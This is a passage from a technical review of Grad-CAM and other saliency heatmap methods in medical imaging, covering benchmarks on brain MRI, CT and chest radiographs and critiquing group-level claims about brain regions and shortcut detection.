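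### What pre-training does to a heatmap

Medical researchers often start with a network already trained to classify photographs, because they have too few scans to train one from scratch. This earlier training is called pre-training, and the later training on scans is called fine-tuning. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, tested how pre-training affects heatmaps. They took two-dimensional brain slices from about 1,000 healthy young adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each slice, either all round or all irregular. They then trained a VGG-16 network to tell the two kinds of slice apart.

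One version of the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, and the other had been pretrained to classify lesion-free brain slices by sex. Oliveira and colleagues then fine-tuned between one and all five of the network's convolutional blocks and left the rest unchanged. They scored each heatmap by the share of its brightest pixels that lay on lesions.

The networks pre-trained on ImageNet classified the slices more accurately than those pre-trained on MRI. But when Oliveira and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy, pre-training on MRI gave better heatmaps with every method they tried. A researcher who picks a network by accuracy alone may therefore get worse heatmaps. Heatmaps from the same network also ranged from very good to very poor, even for correctly classified slices.

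The ImageNet versions produced their worst heatmaps when only the first one or two blocks were fine-tuned and the later layers kept their ImageNet weights. The later layers are therefore the more likely cause, which gives some support to the idea that deep layers trained on photographs are a poor fit for brain images. Oliveira and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that early layers don't transfer well from photographs to scans, but by their description, those were the layers they retrained.

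Pre-training on photographs doesn't explain the reversal, because Siegel and colleagues describe none for their brain networks. Oliveira and colleagues also didn't test Grad-CAM, which might be harmed more than the methods they tried because it depends so heavily on the last feature maps.

### What the deep layers of brain networks contain

There is little direct evidence on whether networks trained on brain scans build complex features from simple ones. *Multi-task Collaborative Pre-training and Individual-adaptive-tokens Fine-tuning* (2023) examined a vision transformer for brain images layer by layer. When the researchers removed all features that correlated with age, predictions of cognitive test scores became slightly worse in the first three layers and hardly changed in the deeper ones. They suggest that early layers pick up simple age-related features and deeper layers pick up more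 abstract information about cognition. If so, these networks have some kind of hierarchy, though perhaps not one made of objects and parts.

*GenFAR* (2026) maps how strongly features of brain structure learned from 49,246 MRI scans correlate with the volume of each brain region. The paper notes that these features probably also reflect texture, shape and interactions between regions, which volumes don't capture.

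Neither analysis shows where on the network's grid the information is, which matters most for Grad-CAM. One could test this on Siegel and colleagues' networks without training them further. For each cell of the final layer, one would fit a linear regression that predicts the corrected phenotype from the values of the 2,048 feature maps at that cell, using several thousand people. If the cell over the putamen predicts the putamen's brightness best, the information is in the right place and Grad-CAM fails to show it. If a distant cell predicts it better, the information has moved, and no method that uses only this layer is likely to recover its original location.

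### An experiment to separate the causes

An easy first step would be to group the 7,769 photographs by object size. Siegel and colleagues report their results by type of object instead. If Grad-CAM's advantage over SmoothGrad disappeared for objects smaller than one cell, about 2% of the picture, object size could explain most of the reversal without anything specific to brain scans.

A full experiment would change one property at a time. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* describes software that could supply the brain images. It changes the overall shape of an average brain to make each simulated person different, then deforms a local region to represent a disease. The researcher decides which images get which local change, so the correct region is known. The software can only deform the brain, so bright lesions would have to come from a method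 like Oliveira and colleagues'. For the photographs, one could paste an object into ordinary scenes.

Both sets would use flat images and the same network design and scoring. The target would fill either a tenth of a heatmap cell or ten cells, and would either stay in one place or move around. The network would use it to predict either a class or a number. With two kinds of image, that makes 16 combinations, and training each one five times would produce 80 networks. Each heatmap's score should be compared with the best score possible on its grid, so that small targets don't lose points automatically.

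| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM misses small targets in both kinds of image | Coarse grid |
| It misses targets of both sizes, but only in brain images | Domain mismatch |
| It fails when the output is a number, and recovers without the ReLU | Clipping |
| It fails only when the target stays in one place | Alignment of the scans |

More than one of these could be true. Repeating a few of the combinations with whole volumes would then show whether the third dimension adds a separate problem.

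## Tests on tumours, CT scans and chest radiographs

Outside UK Biobank, researchers have tested Grad-CAM on brain tumours, sinus disease and abnormalities on chest X-rays. It often finds the general area of a large target but tends to miss small ones. Most of these tests score the heatmap against an expert's outline, so they measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

### Chairs, tables and halves of brains

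*SE3D* (2024) is a benchmark for heatmaps from three-dimensional networks. Such a benchmark needs class labels to train the network and outlines to score the heatmaps, and few medical collections have both. BraTS, a public collection of MRI scans from patients with glioma (*SE3D* wrongly calls them CT), has expert outlines but no healthy people. The SE3D team therefore split about 300 scans into left and right halves and trained a network to tell halves with a tumour from halves without one. The team discarded halves whose tumour filled less than 0.3% of the volume, or about 13 cubic centimetres, so only large pieces of tumour remained.

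Other networks classified objects in volumes of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels as chairs or tables. One set of volumes came from computer models and two came from scans of real rooms, one with the objects' surroundings and one without.

In the table, box accuracy is the share of test volumes in which a box around the heatmap's largest bright patch has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the correct box. Dice measures how well the bright voxels overlap with the outlined region. For both measures, each method uses the cut-off that gives it the best score.

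| Test set (network's accuracy) | Box accuracy: Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Saliency Tubes | Dice: Grad-CAM | HiResCAM | Saliency Tubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer models (99%) | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Scanned objects, isolated (92%) | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Scanned objects with surroundings (92%) | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Brain halves (80%) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

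Box accuracy is a stricter measure in three dimensions than in two. A box of the right size that is off by 15% of its width along every axis has an IoU of 0.57 in a flat picture but 0.44 in a volume, so a cut-off such as 0.5 would accept it only in the picture. But Grad-CAM's Dice scores are poor too. It scored about 0.18 on the computer models, which fill about a tenth of their volumes, and a heatmap that highlighted the whole volume would score about the same. Thin chair legs are hard to trace on a coarse grid, which may partly explain the low scores.

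The results seem to count against HiResCAM, the method with the proof of faithfulness. They are also odd, because these networks end in global average pooling and one linear layer, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap if both use the feature maps directly before that pooling. The heatmaps must therefore have come from earlier feature maps. Each convolutional block probably ends in max pooling, as such blocks often do, which would explain the difference. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so the derivative is zero in all the other cells. HiResCAM would then mark scattered single cells, while Grad-CAM, which averages the derivatives, would keep the patch in one piece. Box accuracy depends on the largest connected patch, so scattered cells would lower it even if they all lay on the object. Dice doesn't require a connected patch, and HiResCAM beat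 Grad-CAM on Dice in all four rows.

Saliency Tubes, a method for video networks, weights the final feature maps by the output layer's weights, much as CAM does. Its lead is doubtful evidence for *SE3D*'s view that methods designed for volumes are better. Respond-CAM was also designed for volumes, but its box accuracy was below Grad-CAM's in the first two rows (0.11 and 0.01), slightly above it in the third (0.21) and equal to it in the fourth. In a network of this kind, a CAM-like method should nearly match Grad-CAM, so the differences probably come more from where each program read the feature maps and how it processed them afterwards.

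The zero for brain halves means Grad-CAM practically never drew an acceptable box around a tumour. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the network was wrong in a fifth of cases and the team made every heatmap for the correct class, even when the network had chosen the other one. The network may also have used displaced tissue outside the tumour outline, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspected their own network did.

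Another of the benchmark's tests is easier to interpret. The network has to tell aeroplanes from benches, and each volume holds one of these beside an irrelevant object from another class. Grad-CAM put 75% of its total value in the relevant half, compared with 71% for HiResCAM, 79% for Respond-CAM and 50% for a uniform heatmap. Some of the value in the other half may be faithful to the network's computation, because the network had to process the second object to disregard it.

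### Which MRI sequence mattered

Both the BraTS network and Osadebey and colleagues' glioma network received four MRI sequences of each brain. A sequence is a way of running the scanner that brings out particular properties of tissue. T1-weighted images taken after an injection of contrast agent show where a tumour has broken down the blood-brain barrier, and FLAIR images show the swelling around the tumour. A doctor would want to know which sequences each network relied on.

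Grad-CAM cannot answer, because the network merges the sequences in its first layer. Each filter there has separate weights for each sequence, and the layer adds up the results straight away:

$$A^k_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(b^k + \sum_{s=1}^{4}\sum_{q} f^k_{s,q}\,x_{s,\,p+q}\right)$$

Here $x_{s,\,p+q}$ is the brightness of sequence $s$ at a voxel near position $p$, $f^k_{s,q}$ is the filter's weight for it and $b^k$ is a constant. The sum is 3 whether the contrast image contributes 3 and the FLAIR image 0, or the other way round. If the sums match for every filter, the later layers receive the same numbers and Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap. Choosing an earlier layer doesn't help, because the first feature maps already combine the sequences.

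*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) examined heatmaps for multi-modal images and concluded that existing methods did not meet clinical requirements. SmoothGrad and LRP can at least score each voxel separately in every sequence. A user of Grad-CAM could instead replace one or more sequences with an average image and record how the prediction changes. Four sequences allow only 16 combinations, so it's practical to try them all, although the mixed images may be unlike anything in the training data. Alternatively, a network with a separate branch for each sequence would produce a separate Grad-CAM heatmap for each one.

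### Large tumours on single slices

In *BrainFusionNet*, Chidambaram and Venugopal (2026) present what may be the best published result for Grad-CAM on tumours. They trained a network to classify MRI slices as one of three tumour types or no tumour, applied it to BraTS slices without further training, and compared the heatmaps with the expert outlines. They report a mean Dice coefficient of 0.82 on 400 slices. On average, the bright area of the heatmap covered 93% of the tumour, and 75% of the bright area lay within the tumour.

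Their choice of slices and outlines suits a coarse heatmap, because they used only slices where the tumour filled at least 1% of the picture and included the surrounding swelling in their outlines. The network's final grid has 7 × 7 cells, each covering 2% of the picture. They counted everything above 40% of the heatmap's maximum as bright. When the heatmap is enlarged bilinearly, one bright cell surrounded by zeros becomes a patch covering about 1.9% of the picture, close to the smallest this procedure can draw. If that patch covers the whole of a tumour that fills 1% of the picture, the Dice coefficient is 0.69, and larger tumours can score higher. For a round lesion 5 millimetres across, the best possible score would be about 0.04.

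Chidambaram and Venugopal report separate results for four example slices, all from high-grade gliomas. Those four average 0.6994 for IoU, 92.81% for coverage, 74.81% for the share of the bright area on the tumour and 25.19% for the share off it, exactly the figures given for the whole test. Only the Dice coefficient differs, at 0.8219 for the four examples and 0.8169 in the summary. It is therefore unclear whether the overall results describe 400 slices or four. Chidambaram and Venugopal also don't show how the scores change with other cut-offs. The mean of 0.67 that Andrianos and colleagues found for whole gliomas in 82 patients is probably a better guide.

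Grad-CAM's results are much worse on smaller tumours. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, trained six networks on the same four-way task and scored Grad-CAM on 165 test slices with expert outlines. The tumour filled 1.6% of the image on average. The first two networks in the table are convolutional and the other four are transformers. The last column comes from a subset of 40 slices.

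| Network | Brightest point on tumour | Share of heatmap on tumour | Lift | Share of heatmap in outer border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 25.5% | 9.5% | 5.8 | 3.9% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 13.9% | 8.5% | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| Swin-V2-S | 8.5% | 5.5% | 3.4 | 0.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 17.6% | 6.0% | 3.7 | 32.9% |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 7.3% | 2.0% | 1.2 | 35.2% |
| DINOv2-L | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.5 | 41.5% |

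Even the best network's heatmaps peaked on the tumour in only a quarter of the slices. Poor classification can't be the reason, since all six networks were right on more than 98% of the test images from the source that supplied the outlines. Those images were an easy test, though, because all but six of the 165 outlined slices had a near-duplicate in the training data or came from a patient who also appeared there. Across the whole test set, 36% of the images had a near-duplicate in the training data. Chidambaram and Venugopal used a release of the same public collection, so near-duplicates may have contributed to their 99.8% accuracy on it.

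Asare concludes that the heatmaps located tumours poorly, but the convolutional networks did better on one measure than their low scores suggest. This measure is the IoU between the tumour and the brightest fifth of the heatmap, and EfficientNetV2-M scored 0.076. A tumour that fills 1.6% of the picture can't score more than about 0.08, even when it lies entirely within the brightest fifth. The average scores imply that roughly 94% of the tumour area was inside the brightest fifth for EfficientNetV2-M and 91% for ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny. If the brain fills half the picture, a random patch of the same size inside the brain would contain 40% of the tumour area on average. These networks' heatmaps therefore carried information about where the tumour was, even though their peaks usually missed it.

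The problem seems to be faithfulness for three of the transformers. ViT-L/16, DINOv2-L and MedSigLIP-448 had at least a third of their heatmap in the outer border of the image. But when Asare blacked out everything except the brain, their accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. When only the background was left, their accuracy was between 26% and 32%, and chance is 25%. The networks evidently didn't need the background that Grad-CAM highlighted. In a transformer, each patch can take in information from all the others, so a border patch that Grad-CAM highlights may hold information from the tumour.

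The convolutional networks may have relied on more than the tumour. In Asare's occlusion test, the patch with the greatest effect on the prediction was on the tumour in 5% of slices for ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny and 15% for EfficientNetV2-M. This doesn't prove that the networks ignored the tumours, because a tumour may still be recognisable with one patch covered. But it also doesn't support the idea that a faithful heatmap would have peaked on the tumour.

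### Volumes from CT and other scanners

The SE3D team also tried to include CT scans of kidneys and lungs, but couldn't train networks accurate enough for a fair test. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* (Dalena, Scagni and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few numerical checks on CT volumes. Its network sorted 776 scans into chronic sinus inflammation with polyps, the same condition without polyps, and controls with an eye-socket disease. It was right for 75% of the 155 test patients.

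In a trial on 30 scans, Grad-CAM produced a usable heatmap for only one. The network has fully connected layers after its last convolution, so the derivatives can be positive in some cells of a feature map and negative in others, and they largely cancelled out when averaged. If a map's derivatives are (2, −2, 1, −1), their mean is zero and the map disappears from the heatmap, however much its individual cells matter. A blank heatmap is easier to recognise as a failure than a bright patch over the wrong organ.

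Dalena and colleagues switched to HiResCAM, which produced a usable heatmap for every test patient. But in 38 of the 155, the heatmap peaked outside the patient's body (3 of 79 controls, 16 of 45 patients without polyps and 19 of 31 with polyps). On average, 41% of the heatmap's total lay in the surrounding air. The team suspects that the network relied on shortcuts, such as differences in how clinics framed or acquired the scans. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't cover this network because it has two fully connected layers.

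Some of those peaks could also come from enlarging the heatmap. The published number of weights, 69,667, fits only if the convolutions use no padding, which means that they add no empty border around the volume. The final grid then has 6 × 6 × 6 cells. Numbering the cells along one axis from $n = 0$ to 5 and the voxels from 0 to 149, the centre of the tissue that a cell responds to and the place where ordinary enlargement puts the cell are

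$$\text{centre of the tissue} = 16n + 28.5, \qquad \text{place in the heatmap} = 25n + 12$$

The last cell's true centre is at voxel 108.5, but the heatmap shows it at voxel 137, which is 28.5 millimetres too far out. The first cell is 16.5 millimetres too far out in the opposite direction. The sinuses lie just behind the face, so a cell that responded to them could appear as a bright spot in the air in front of the face. The difference between the groups doesn't show whether this misplacement explains the peaks outside the head, because the network may use different cells for different diagnoses. Someone with access to the maps could check by placing each cell at its true centre and counting the outside peaks again.

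In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist with five years' experience rated 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps from a three-dimensional ResNet, 50 from each of three clinical collections, without knowing which method had made them. Thirty-seven heatmaps highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, but none pointed to the lesion's core. The paper compares these results with those of its own method, whose heatmaps probably look different enough to weaken the blinding. But the rating bias would have to be very large for a good method to be rated as missing the lesion's core in all 150 heatmaps.

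### Chest radiographs

The best-known warnings about medical heatmaps come from chest radiographs, which are flat, so the third dimension can't explain the problems. Arun and colleagues (2021) applied eight heatmap methods to networks that detected pneumonia or pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). According to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, they concluded that heatmaps need more scrutiny before anyone uses them in high-risk medical settings.

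*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared saliency methods with radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, a radiology news report, the study tested seven methods on three network designs, with 30 networks trained for each combination to look for ten findings. Grad-CAM generally did better than the other six methods, but all seven did worse than radiologists.

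The team's first analysis compared Grad-CAM alone with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined the findings on 668 radiographs. Three others then outlined them independently and marked the most representative point for each finding. Each point counted as a hit if it lay inside the first pair's outline, and Grad-CAM's brightest pixel was scored the same way.

| Finding | Grad-CAM hits | Radiologists' hits |
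|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 90% | 97% |
| Enlarged central chest | 76% | 95% |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) | 62% | 51% |
| Pneumothorax | 40% | 100% |
| Lung lesion | 22% | 86% |

The radiologists' scores matter because radiologists disagree about the outlines of some findings. They agreed with one another on consolidation only half the time, so a heatmap can't be expected to hit it every time. Grad-CAM scored higher than the radiologists on consolidation, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Radiologists usually agreed on where lung lesions were, but Grad-CAM usually missed them. The pneumothorax result is based on only about a dozen cases.

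An enlarged heart is also an easy target for the pointing game, since it's large and sits in much the same place in everyone. Grad-CAM did much worse at outlining the heart than at pointing to it, with a mean IoU of 0.28 against 0.71 for the radiologists. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 0.03.

Size and shape explain part of the pattern. In the first analysis, IoU rose by about 0.06 for every 10% more of the picture that a finding covered. It was lower for long, thin findings and those with irregular outlines. A pneumothorax is often a narrow rim of air along the lung, so a heatmap made from 14 × 14 cells will also cover a good deal of lung. Radiologists' outlines also agreed less on small findings, but agreement was no lower on irregular ones. In the full study, Saporta and colleagues also found that the gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists was widest for small findings and complex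 shapes.

They also found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the network was more confident, although the overall rank correlation in the first analysis was only 0.29. Clipping may contribute to this link, because a low score can leave only a few scattered cells above zero. Grad-CAM was least reliable when the network was unsure, which is when a doctor might most want a heatmap.

Later work has raised the opposite concern, that a coarse heatmap can look right and hide a shortcut. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* compared Grad-CAM with finer gradient heatmaps for the same network. Both kinds marked the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, which are clinically relevant. Grad-CAM also marked some irrelevant features, and the finer heatmaps also picked out heart-monitor wires, tubes and writing on the radiographs. A Grad-CAM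 patch over the lower lung would look the same whether the network had used the lung or a wire crossing it. The finer heatmaps don't prove that the network used the wires, because such methods can highlight any conspicuous object, as in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment. Digitally removing the wires and running the network again would test this more directly.

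## From heatmaps to claims about brain regions

A heatmap explains one prediction for one person, but in most brain studies researchers want to draw conclusions about a disease. They therefore average the heatmaps of many people, divide the average into regions with a brain atlas, and rank the regions or test them for statistical significance. They then discuss the top-ranked regions as places the disease affects.

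Grad-CAM is the method most likely to have produced such a list. Siegel and colleagues take their counts for brain imaging from two earlier reviews. In one, 23 studies used Grad-CAM or CAM and 5 used LRP. In the other, the counts were 9 and 3. Bhati and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 2026 for volumetric scans of all organs, where 21 of 32 studies used Grad-CAM or a related method and 5 used LRP. Only four of the 32 measured the quality of their heatmaps.

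Rahman and colleagues reviewed about 409 neuroimaging studies from 2017 to 2025. They conclude that researchers have used CAM-based methods heavily despite significant limitations, and often choose a method arbitrarily. They also give 21 examples of studies in which researchers supported their heatmaps mainly with intuition, hypotheses or earlier findings.

### What averaging keeps

Averaging removes whatever differs at random between people and keeps whatever they share. Suppose the heatmap value for person $i$ at voxel $v$ is

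$$H_i(v) = a(v) + e_i(v)$$

where $a(v)$ is an artefact that appears in everyone and $e_i(v)$ is random variation with a standard deviation of 1. If the artefact has a height of 0.2, nobody will notice it in a single heatmap. In the average of 400 people, the random variation shrinks to 0.05, and the artefact stands out at four times that level. A genuine pattern would stand out in the same way, so a clean average doesn't show which of the two it is.

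Averaging heatmaps across photographs would blur out many artefacts, because the object that causes them is in a different place each time. Aligned brains have their ventricles at nearly the same coordinates. If Grad-CAM wrongly highlights the ventricle wall in one scan because the edge there is strong, it will probably do so in most of the others.

The atlas then makes the result look more detailed than it is. A brain fills the equivalent of only about 43 cells in the final layer of a standard three-dimensional ResNet-50. An atlas with 120 regions turns those cells into 120 numbers, so one bright cell can raise the values of several neighbouring regions. The 120 values are therefore not separate pieces of evidence, even after correction for 120 statistical tests.

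A significant difference between patients and controls is also less informative than it seems. In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, the cells of the unclipped heatmap average to the output score, apart from a constant. Averaging over each group gives

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{c}\left(\bar L_c^{\,\text{patients}} - \bar L_c^{\,\text{controls}}\right) = \bar y^{\,\text{patients}} - \bar y^{\,\text{controls}}$$

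where $\bar L_c$ is a group's mean heatmap value in cell $c$ and $\bar y$ is its mean score. If the network gives patients higher scores, their heatmaps must be higher somewhere. A significance test that finds such a place has mostly confirmed that the network can classify. The location is the new information, but a cell's evidence can come from tissue several centimetres away.

### Comparing patients with controls

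Jelitzki and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to 101 people with schizophrenia and 91 healthy people. All seven of their networks had average accuracies above 70%, with no significant difference between them, but most of the heatmaps were very different from each other. Four networks failed the first check, which required at least half of the heatmap's value to lie inside the brain. The researchers suspect that these networks had memorised the training scans. Grad-CAM itself could also be the cause, since it highlighted background that some of Asare's transformers didn't need.

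Of the remaining three networks, they kept the two whose heatmaps had clearly different centres in patients and controls. They then tested whether those heatmaps differed between the groups. Choosing networks because their heatmaps differed makes a later test more likely to show a difference, so the p-values are too low.

The control heatmaps may also have been computed with a different formula from the patients' heatmaps. Each network had a single output, and Jelitzki and colleagues describe the heatmaps for controls as counterfactual explanations. In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues produce such explanations by reversing the sign of the derivatives. Suppose two cells have totals of +2 and −1 in every brain, healthy or not. After negative values are clipped to zero, the patients' heatmaps show 2 and 0, while the controls' heatmaps, with the sign reversed, show 0 and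 1. Each cell would then separate the groups perfectly, even though the brains were identical there. If Jelitzki and colleagues used this procedure, their test partly measured the difference between the two formulas.

They found one connected cluster of differing voxels for each network. The ResNet18 cluster has 342,354 voxels, but that network's entire input has only 262,144, so the count must refer to a different grid or contain an error. When they kept the 1% of voxels with the largest differences in each cluster, the two networks had no voxel in common. They therefore took the top 1% of the overlap between the full clusters. Two regions, the right superior frontal gyrus and part of the right inferior frontal gyrus, appeared in both networks' lists and in the list for the overlap.

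Jelitzki and colleagues consider the result plausible because earlier studies of schizophrenia also report changes in frontal regions. But research on schizophrenia has also found changes in temporal and subcortical regions. Frontal and temporal regions alone make up more than half of the cortex, so a randomly placed bright patch would often match earlier findings too. The study provides good evidence that networks with similar accuracy can have very different heatmaps. It doesn't show that either network used the two frontal regions, which remain candidates for further testing.

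### Comparing a region with the rest of the brain

In *Neural decoding of Aristotle tactile illusion using deep learning-based fMRI classification*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied an illusion in which a person with crossed fingers touches one ball and feels two, and a reverse illusion in which two balls feel like one. Thirty people felt both kinds of touch while functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, recorded their brain activity. A small three-dimensional network distinguished the two illusions with 68% accuracy and identified whether the reverse illusion occurred with 80% accuracy. In the second task, always answering "no illusion" would have been right for 64% of the recordings.

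The researchers averaged each person's Grad-CAM values within 120 atlas regions and tested whether each region's values were above the average for all regions and people. Seven regions, including five parietal ones, passed this test for the first task. The researchers interpret these seven as involved in the illusion.

This test measures how consistent the heatmaps are across people. No heatmap is perfectly even, so some regions must lie above the average. If a region is above it in all 30 people, the uncorrected p-value is about 0.000000002, however small the excess. Lee and colleagues note that the regional values varied little between people and take this as a sign of robustness, but a shared artefact would also vary little. The five parietal regions are neighbours, so one broad patch in the heatmaps could account for all of them. Training the same network on shuffled labels and repeating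 the analysis would be a useful control, because any region that still passed would do so for some reason other than the illusion.

The network may also have learned to recognise people rather than the reverse illusion. Lee and colleagues divided the data by trial, so recordings from the same person could appear in both the training and validation sets. If some people feel the reverse illusion more often than others, a network could do well by recognising the person. This would also explain why the networks failed to identify which stimulus was applied, with accuracies of around 50%, since everyone received each stimulus equally often and recognising the person wouldn't help.

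Finger movements are another possible shortcut. Participants reported one ball with the left index finger and two with the left middle finger, and they gave the first answer between two periods of stimulation. The blood-oxygen signal lags several seconds behind brain activity, so the second recording could contain traces of that movement. The supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, was one of the regions that passed in the second task. Testing the network on people who were not in its training data would rule out recognition of individuals as a shortcut, and varying which finger meant "one" would rule out finger movement.

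The results support only the claim that the recordings contained some information related to the participants' answers. They don't establish that this information came from the listed regions or concerned the illusion itself.

### A bright spot at the edge of the image

Akinmuleya, Akano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI*, were more careful about their heatmaps. They tested four foundation models, large networks pre-trained on many scans for various tasks, on scans from 88 people in Nigeria with dementia, Parkinson's disease or neither. They left the pre-trained weights unchanged and trained only a final linear layer. A three-dimensional vision transformer that they trained from scratch for comparison did best, with 53% accuracy on a pair of MRI sequences for which always answering "dementia" would have scored 41%.

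The researchers averaged the Grad-CAM heatmaps within each diagnosis and rescaled each average to the range 0 to 1. Two of the foundation models had diffuse heatmaps that covered the whole image. The transformer trained from scratch had a bright spot at one side of the image for nearly every type of scan. They suggest that this network may have used a shortcut, and add that the heatmaps cannot establish causality.

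The evidence supports no more than that, because averaging preserves any spot that appears in the same place in everyone, whether it comes from the scans, the network or Grad-CAM. Rescaling also gives every average a maximum of 1, which hides how strong the original evidence was. The researchers could learn more by blanking out that side of every image and measuring the accuracy again.

The heatmaps could also fail to reveal a more obvious shortcut, which is age. The healthy participants had a mean age of 34, while the people with dementia and Parkinson's disease had mean ages of 65 and 61. A network would have an advantage if it just recognised older brains, which it could do from enlarged ventricles and a thinner cortex. Because these are also signs of dementia, even a perfectly faithful heatmap would look medically sensible.

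### Opposite findings in multiple sclerosis

A group comparison like these produced the contradiction that prompted Siegel and colleagues to test heatmap methods. They trained a ResNet-50 to predict age from a T2-FLAIR scan. Such networks tend to overestimate the age of people with brain diseases, and researchers use heatmaps to identify which brain changes cause the overestimate. The team compared 142 people who had multiple sclerosis with healthy people matched for age, sex, education, income and other characteristics.

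For each heatmap method, the researchers kept only the evidence that raised the predicted age, smoothed the heatmaps and divided each one by its 99th percentile. They then tested every voxel for a difference between patients and controls, adjusting for age and sex and correcting for the number of tests.

With Grad-CAM, LRP and Guided Backpropagation, the area around the lateral ventricles was more important in patients with multiple sclerosis than in controls. A researcher would conclude that the network mistook ventricles enlarged by the disease for a sign of ageing. With SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and Input × Gradient, the same area was less important in patients, which suggests the opposite, that the network had learned to discount changes caused by disease, perhaps because some people in the training data had undiagnosed multiple sclerosis. Both findings were statistically significant and recurred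 when the team trained a second network from different random starting weights.

Siegel and colleagues argue that the two explanations can't both be true. The heatmaps could be compatible, though, because the methods measure different things. Suppose the effect of large ventricles on the predicted age levels off at ten extra years. In a patient at that limit, the ventricles contribute ten years, but a slight further change would make no difference. LRP could then give a high value and SmoothGrad a low one, and both would be right. However, DeepLIFT compares the scan with a reference image instead of measuring the effect of a slight change, and its results agreed with SmoothGrad's. Levelling off is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

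Dividing by the 99th percentile can also create a difference between groups. If the ventricles have a value of 4 in both groups, but the 99th percentile is 8 in controls and 10 in patients, the rescaled values are 0.5 and 0.4. The ventricles would appear less important in patients only because values in other regions were higher.

SmoothGrad did much better on targets with a known location, which is a reason to trust its version more, but it could still be wrong in this case. A direct test would be to edit the patients' scans so that their ventricles have a normal size, then run the network again. If the predicted ages fell by several years, the enlargement had been raising them.

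### Comparing networks to find a shortcut

Some questions may need less precision than a claim about a particular structure. OSCAR, a method from Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, uses heatmaps to check whether a network relies on a characteristic such as sex when it should be recognising a disease. It compares three networks:

- the network under test, whose training data may link the disease with sex
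- a network trained to predict sex
- a baseline network trained to recognise the disease from more balanced data

For each network, OSCAR averages the heatmap within every region, ranks the regions for each person and takes each region's median rank over all the people. It then measures how closely the tested network's ranking resembles the sex network's, after removing what both share with the baseline. This is a partial correlation:

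$$\rho = \frac{r_{ts} - r_{tb}\,r_{sb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{tb}^2)(1-r_{sb}^2)}}$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, and $t$, $s$ and $b$ stand for the tested, sex and baseline networks. If the tested and sex networks each have a correlation of 0.8 with the baseline, one would expect a correlation of 0.64 between them from that alone, so $\rho$ is zero at that value. If the correlation between them is instead 0.9, $\rho$ is 0.72.

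This design can cancel some of Grad-CAM's faults. The three networks have the same architecture and the heatmaps come from the same layer, so an artefact of the grid should affect all three rankings, and controlling for the baseline removes much of it. The comparison can work even if the heatmaps peak on the wrong structure, as long as networks that use similar evidence produce similar rankings.

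For the three-dimensional test, Achara and colleagues used brain scans from ADNI, a 3D ResNet-50 and an atlas with 95 regions. They deliberately skewed the tested network's training data so that 459 of the 467 scans with Alzheimer's disease came from men and 859 of the 880 healthy scans from women. With Grad-CAM at the final convolutional layer, the partial correlation was 0.89. Neighbouring regions share cells, so there are fewer than 95 independent values, but even with 20, a correlation this high would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The correlation also weakened as they added scans that broke the link between sex and disease.

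OSCAR is less convincing as a way of locating the shortcut. Its map of the regions that contributed most to the correlation depends on Grad-CAM putting the evidence in the right place. Achara and colleagues caution against reading these regions as a precise location of sex differences, partly because the sex network was right only 79% of the time. Detecting the shortcut doesn't require heatmaps, since anyone with the sex labels that OSCAR needs can check whether the network does worse on women with Alzheimer's disease and on healthy men. The main advantage of heatmaps over this simpler test is that they also show a location, but the location is the least reliable information they provide.

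The method also requires well-aligned images and can only test for a characteristic that someone has thought of and labelled. On photographs of faces, reducing the weight of the suspicious regions raised one network's accuracy for its worst-performing group from 21% to 75%. Achara and colleagues didn't try this correction on brain scans.

### Checking a claim about a region

The most direct check is to mask the region in every scan and retrain the network, as Siegel and colleagues did to validate their targets. If accuracy hardly changes, other tissue contains the same information, though the original network may still have used the region. The mask should have the same shape in every scan so that it doesn't reveal the size of the structure it covers.

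Jelitzki and colleagues could apply this to the right superior frontal gyrus, but only a large drop in accuracy would be informative. With 192 scans and an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error is roughly 3 percentage points, so a drop of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance. Masking an equally large region elsewhere would show how much accuracy falls when any tissue is missing. Training several networks for each mask would show how much accuracy varies by chance between training runs.

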